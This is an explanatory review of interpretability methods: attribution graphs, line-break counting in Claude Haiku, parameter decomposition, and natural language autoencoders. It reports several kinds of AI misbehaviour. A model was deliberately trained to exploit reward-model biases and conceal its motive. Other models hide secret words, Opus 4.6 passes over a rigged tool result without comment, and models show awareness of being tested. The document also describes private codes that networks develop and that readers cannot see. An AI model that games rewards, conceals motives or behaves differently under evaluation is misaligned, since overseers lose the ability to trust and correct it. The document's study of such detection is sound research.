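Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But if the model strengthens its Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the shorter explanation leaves out part of the mechanism.

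### The replacement model

Swapping every MLP for its imitation gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident.

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original reached any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They held the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and normalization factors fixed at the values recorded from the original model. They also added an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.

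The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because error terms make up for whatever the features miss. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

### An attribution graph for one prompt

With attention and normalization fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, then

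$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Suppose $t$ receives input from one feature at strength 4 with weight 0.5, another at strength 3 with weight −0.2, and an error term that contributes 0.8. Its total input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.2, of which 0.8 has no explanation.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. In the graph for "DAG", features for each of the three words contribute to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. These in turn contribute to features that promote "DAG".

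A full graph can have millions of connections, so the team keeps only the nodes and connections that most affect the output. The default setting removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones by hand.

The team used two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through error terms. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it includes only influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39 percent of the influence on the output started at error terms. The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If 80 percent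 of the input at each step has a known source, only 64 percent is explained after two steps. With ordinary transcoders, the same prompt had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37.

### Where the graphs fail

Some graphs consist almost entirely of error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

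Fixing the attention patterns causes a more systematic gap. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct.

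The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain the model's output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To find these inactive features, the team had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They change a group of features there, usually by reversing the sign of their strengths, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

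For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the two separate paths but not a precise account of how the model works out the last digit.

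Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature in the original model. When the team made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially in later layers.

The checks on individual graphs are also lenient. The team usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and kept attention fixed during the intervention too.

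### How Claude counts the characters in a line

The most detailed case concerns line breaks. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which aren't labeled with their length in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

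In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the element were tin, the word would fit.

An attribution graph gave a first outline of how the model predicts a line break. Features for the current position and for the width of the previous line feed into features for the space remaining, which combine with features for the planned next word to predict the break. To explain how the model compares the position with the width, the team extended the method to show which features determine where an attention head attends.

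Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head attends to that break early in a line and spreads its attention over recent tokens further on. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of four characters, corrected if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Each head's estimate is crude, but the summed outputs of five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the two layers reached 0.97.

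The model represents the count and the line width as positions on two curves. To compare them, some attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A circle shows why this works. Suppose each character moves the count $i$ and the width $k$ by 2 degrees, and a head turns the count by a further 10 degrees. The overlap between the two is then

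$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\big),$$

which peaks when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 80. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 49 in a 50-character line would give 2,450 and a count of 40 in an 80-character line would give 3,200, so the larger result would belong to the line with more space left.

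One head's output isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. In the circle example, the overlap is the same when two characters remain as when eight do. Similarly, one of Haiku's boundary heads gave almost the same output for 5 characters as for 17. Other heads use different rotations, and their combined output distinguishes these cases.

In the model's late layers, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate the combinations that need a line break from those that don't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations had an AUC of 0.91.

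Interventions support the account. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the count substantially damaged predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the count in the aluminum example with the average activation for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

The team also used the mechanism to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage in some code listings. Inserting it into the aluminum text, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code, and pairs that drew more attention tended to disrupt it more.

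### Ten features or one curve

The character count can be described as a set of features or as a curve. Ten features cover overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and two are usually active at once. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks, so the features tile the curve, as an SAE's features may do in theory.

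The features made the mechanism easier to find. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes, but made little progress because they didn't know what to look for. They had not distinguished the current count from the line width, or expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. The features revealed both quantities, but their roles became clear only after the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

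The curve made the comparison easier to understand. A boundary head can be described in terms of features, as a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, or in terms of curves, as a rotation. After finding one boundary head, the team used the geometry to predict correctly that there would be others. They call the extra effort of working with many small features a "complexity tax".

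But researchers can draw the curve only after they identify the quantity and measure it in many texts, which is easy for a character count and much harder for most concepts. For the steps that choose the next word, the team had only features.

Ordinary probes can also miss the curved shape of a representation. A linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 because the curve rises steadily along one direction, so the high score does not mean that the model stores the count along a straight line.

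### Reading features from weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* interprets features from the model's weights instead of the texts that activate them. Multiplying a feature's output direction by the matrix that produces next-token scores gives the tokens the feature promotes. Comparing its input direction with the model's token embeddings gives the tokens that activate it. The next layer's attention weights show how the feature affects which positions that layer attends to.

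In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of SAE features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". That share depends on thresholds that the researchers set partly by inspection, but deletion tests confirmed the effects. In 88 to 100 percent of matched pairs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, deleting such a feature changed the score of its main token more than deleting the matched feature did. Other features mainly steered the next layer's attention, a role that a text-based label would probably miss. The method measures only direct effects on tokens and the next attention layer, so it can miss features that act through several later steps.

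Weights can also show how two features are connected in general, rather than on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measured these connections by multiplying the output direction of one feature by the input direction of another. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because two features that are never active together can still have overlapping directions. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together helped, but this requires data from running the model on text and can miss cases where one feature keeps another inactive. The connections were much clearer among features active on two-digit addition, where the team could test all 10,000 problems.

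### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach examines the model's weights directly, without an imitation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), required too much computation for all but very small models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation needed in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, and a later version works on a complete but small language model.

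For that version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each part reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each token. Training aims to keep the output almost the same when the other parts are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. To enforce this, a program searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. Without this search, two parts that cancel each other could both pass as unnecessary, because removing both changes nothing, even though removing only one would change the output.

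The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Gemma-2-2B has. The method found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. With only the needed parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also broke down when the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20.

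Unlike attribution graphs, this method covers attention. In the second layer, one pair of parts was largely responsible for attention to recent tokens. The pair worked across several heads, so studying the heads individually would have split up a single mechanism.

The method also shows that the size of an explanation depends on the test. After "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Fourteen parts were enough to predict the bracket with all the others off, but this circuit failed completely when the program could switch other parts back on. Under the stricter test, a similar prediction earlier in the same text needed 162 parts. Attribution graphs are not tested this way, so their short explanations may also leave out much of what the model uses.

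Bushnaq and colleagues then edited one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

Another option is to train models that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe transformers in which training sets most weights to exactly zero, which makes the circuits for particular tasks much smaller. These models perform worse at a given size and take much more computation to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

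### How typical the traced cases are

These studies show that researchers can trace some mechanisms through a commercial model and predict how it will respond to changes. They don't show how often this is possible, because the teams chose cases likely to work. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on behaviour in which attention was not central, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend tasks that a model performs consistently well, since these probably have clearer mechanisms. Barez and colleagues criticize the field for reporting selected examples without failures or coverage statistics, although *Circuit Tracing* publishes several failures. Barez and colleagues also say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it describes.

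Even the line-breaking account is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it handles uncertainty about the character count, or what it does when several next words are plausible.

The computation required also limits the number of case studies. The size of a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. By the formula Barez and colleagues give, a full set for Gemma-2-2B with 32 features per dimension would have about 64 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as the model. They estimate that training one for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,844 hours on H100 GPUs, and they found few uses of the method so far. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) is one. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies ordinary transcoders to Gemma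 3 4B, which takes images and text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating some of the grouping and labelling.

Labels are another source of error. From sample texts, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it was in fact a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on every two-digit addition problem. Researchers have no such complete list of inputs for checking the label of a feature involved in refusing a request.

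## Autoencoders that describe activations in words

When a method breaks activations into features, someone then has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step because its code is a description in ordinary English. One network writes a description of an activation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

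### From activation to text and back

Both networks start as copies of the language model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the activation replaces the list of numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens.

The second network, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The verbalizer never sees the text that the original model was processing, and the reconstructor sees only the description. With activations scaled to length 1, the loss is

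$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for the activation $h$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The team cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about the model's internal state.

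The two networks then train together on the loss above. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of words, which can't change slightly the way numbers can. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to what it learned in the warm start.

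By the end of training, explained variance had risen to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each tenfold increase in training steps raised it by about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

### Why the description does not have to be true

The loss depends on the description only through the reconstruction $R(z)$. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever an activation represents a compass. The reconstructor can learn that "mirror" stands for a compass, and the error will be as small as if the verbalizer had written "compass". The descriptions could even be gibberish. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while explained variance kept rising.

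The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions readable but don't make them accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which NLAs with different warm starts rebuilt activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility.

Fraser-Taliente's team checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not depend much on the exact wording. This test can't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description would still be false after paraphrasing.

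### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activation

The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether this was a plan for the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

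$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z).$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and it switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

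This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the standing instructions stated that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much more common. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and seemed impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

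In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave released NLAs for four open models a kind of vector the NLAs had never been trained on. The researchers made these vectors by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in the classic analogy "king − man + woman ≈ queen". When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one. In analogies where the third word alone never evoked the expected word, 77 to 82 percent of descriptions still named it. The descriptions therefore depend on what the vector contains. These NLAs also recovered the secret word from most of the models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal one.

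In another case, an NLA helped trace a fault to training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This finding strongly supports the explanation, but the counterfactual test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the fault disappears.

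### The auditing game

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. In the auditing game, an AI agent investigates this model and wins if it finds that the model's odd habits all come from exploiting biases the model has learned about.

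Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had helped in earlier versions of the game, but only when their own training data included the invented documents. The agents failed when they used an SAE trained on other data. The SAEs may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. Such an SAE would be little use for finding a motive that no particular document describes.

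Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

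The comparison somewhat favours the NLA because its two networks started as copies of the doctored model, which had trained on the invented documents. Some of what the verbalizer wrote may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This matters little to an auditor, who can use the information either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs read activations accurately. The researchers had also extended the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals could count as proof of the motive.

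Even with an NLA, the agents failed in at least 85 percent of these runs, and they didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. The choice of layer also mattered, since reward-model bias appeared in descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the model but not in those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help.

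### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulations. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were at least related to the subject.

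Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text that the original model had read. The text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93 percent of the claims, depending on the model. An unsupported claim can still be true, since a model can infer things that a text doesn't state. But one description gave three different invented names for a performer whose real name was in the text.

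The descriptions were still informative. A second language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about properties such as the text's topic, sentiment and tense. It also picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. A description can get most details wrong and still narrow down the subject. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

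The two teams got different results on whether training makes confabulation worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same method, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with explained variance at 0.78 to 0.96. The teams used different models and judges, so both results may be right. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

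### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests individual claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces one specific claim with a false alternative, runs the altered description through the reconstructor and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. Reconstruction quality was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim lowered it by more than 0.05 for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The share was 1.6 percent with a stricter threshold and 4.2 percent with a looser one.

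These figures are lower bounds, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28 percent of the time. But other results also suggest that the general meaning of a description matters far more than its details. Paraphrasing the description preserved 89 percent of the score, while masking its content words left 4 percent. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. Many of the details in the descriptions were apparently not in the activations.

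Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on made-up stories, where the true content of every activation is known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description placed her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction score was still 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another wrong word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was relying on false words that had acquired a meaning shared only by the two networks, and Dingeto calls such words private codes.

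The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still affected the reconstruction.

Dingeto did not find such codes in the released Qwen NLA, so there is no direct evidence that they occur in large ones. A similar pattern appeared in a real language model, Pythia-160M, where 48 percent of the words tested affected the reconstruction but only 6 percent were true. To address this, Dingeto trains the language model itself so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. This removed the codes in the made-up stories and raised the share of true words in Pythia to about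 45 percent. The method covers only facts the developer chose in advance, and a finished model needs further training before the method can be applied.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that more accurate details would not solve the deeper problem. They imagine a description that makes two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second claim is the one that would explain the model's behaviour, but the first may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, the second could be deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

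When the second part does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on whether its words move the estimate towards the right activation, not on whether they describe the activation's role correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but Šekrst and Geld point out that those claims were all about the text. The finding therefore does not support claims about what the model was doing with the text.

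Their argument shows that a good score can't establish that an explanation is correct, but it doesn't show how often the explanations are wrong. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether the descriptions help people understand causes. They collected unexpected behaviours by language models and measured which changes to the prompt removed them. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code would do. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

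An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour. It saw the original conversation and could consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that affected the behaviour.

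The agent could read the descriptions but could not steer the model by editing them, as researchers did in the rabbit experiment, because that would have been close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The result therefore shows a limit on what people can learn from reading descriptions.

### Other layers, fact-checking and longer training

An NLA usually reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that this can miss information. They trained an NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then applied it to versions of the model that were hiding a secret word. For six of these models, the NLA revealed the word more reliably when it read an early layer.

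The researchers then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. It got better at revealing the six secret words and at reporting concepts they had injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a summary of earlier positions in the text helped it identify the period when a book was written.

The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, so training rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning information from layer 12 only if it helped predict layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rebuilding five layers and found no clear benefit.

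The team also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model checked each description, and the verbalizer earned extra reward for true claims and lost some for false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate but somewhat reduced sensitivity to injected concepts. When the team applied the same check throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a passage about an event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA checked throughout training wrote only "likely university setting". The checker also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not verify them, so this training gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

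Training for longer helped on some tests and hurt on others. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but after that they diverged:

| What the description had to reveal | Rounds 100 to 500 |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model was hiding | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept injected into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
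| A plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem | Declined |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| The age of a blog's author | No further gain |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No further gain |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout these declines, so a better reconstruction score can go with a less useful description. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information that contributes little to the reconstruction with information that contributes more. For the hint test, they think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, which would fit Karvonen and colleagues' negative result.

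Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead, because they had found a gap in what it measures. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach after reading description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert,$$

which depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows this down to east or west rules out half of the possibilities, but the average is zero either way, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for it.

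Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between east and north, the description "east or west" rules out north and is now worth something. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with the same method | Flow-NLA |
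|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | none | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of the retrained NLAs. Most of the claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions were still unsupported, which is not surprising, since the new reward doesn't depend on whether claims are true either.

### What corroboration can settle

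Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. The easiest check is to compare a description with the text. This catches false claims about the text, but not about how the model processed it.

Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, but the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions and could make the same mistake each time.

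Independent methods provide much better evidence. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

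Suppose a quarter of an NLA's claims are true, and such a check confirms 90 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. Then 75 percent of the confirmed claims will be true. NLAs can thus be a useful source of hypotheses even if most of their claims are false, as long as a good check is available.

Šekrst and Geld object that NLAs often lack a check where people most want to use them, such as finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model has this suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested what changed the measured rate. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower it. Steering the model's activations towards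 awareness of testing raised it, and steering them away lowered it.

These results show that the descriptions respond to some difference between tests and ordinary use. As Šekrst and Geld point out, that difference could be the artificial style or familiar format of the prompts, which the same changes would also affect. The measure can also miss cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found fewer signs of suspicion than appeared in the model's written answers, apparently because the team had applied the NLA to only 50 tokens of each long answer. Applying it to every token quickly becomes impractical because each token requires a description of up to 500 tokens.

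Šekrst and Geld want explanations to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about its role, and to mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them. They suggest testing these with the method from the rabbit experiment, in which a researcher edits the claim, steers the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This works only if the edit changes the reconstruction. In Dingeto's audit, few edits to specific claims changed it measurably, which suggests that many specific claims would remain untested.
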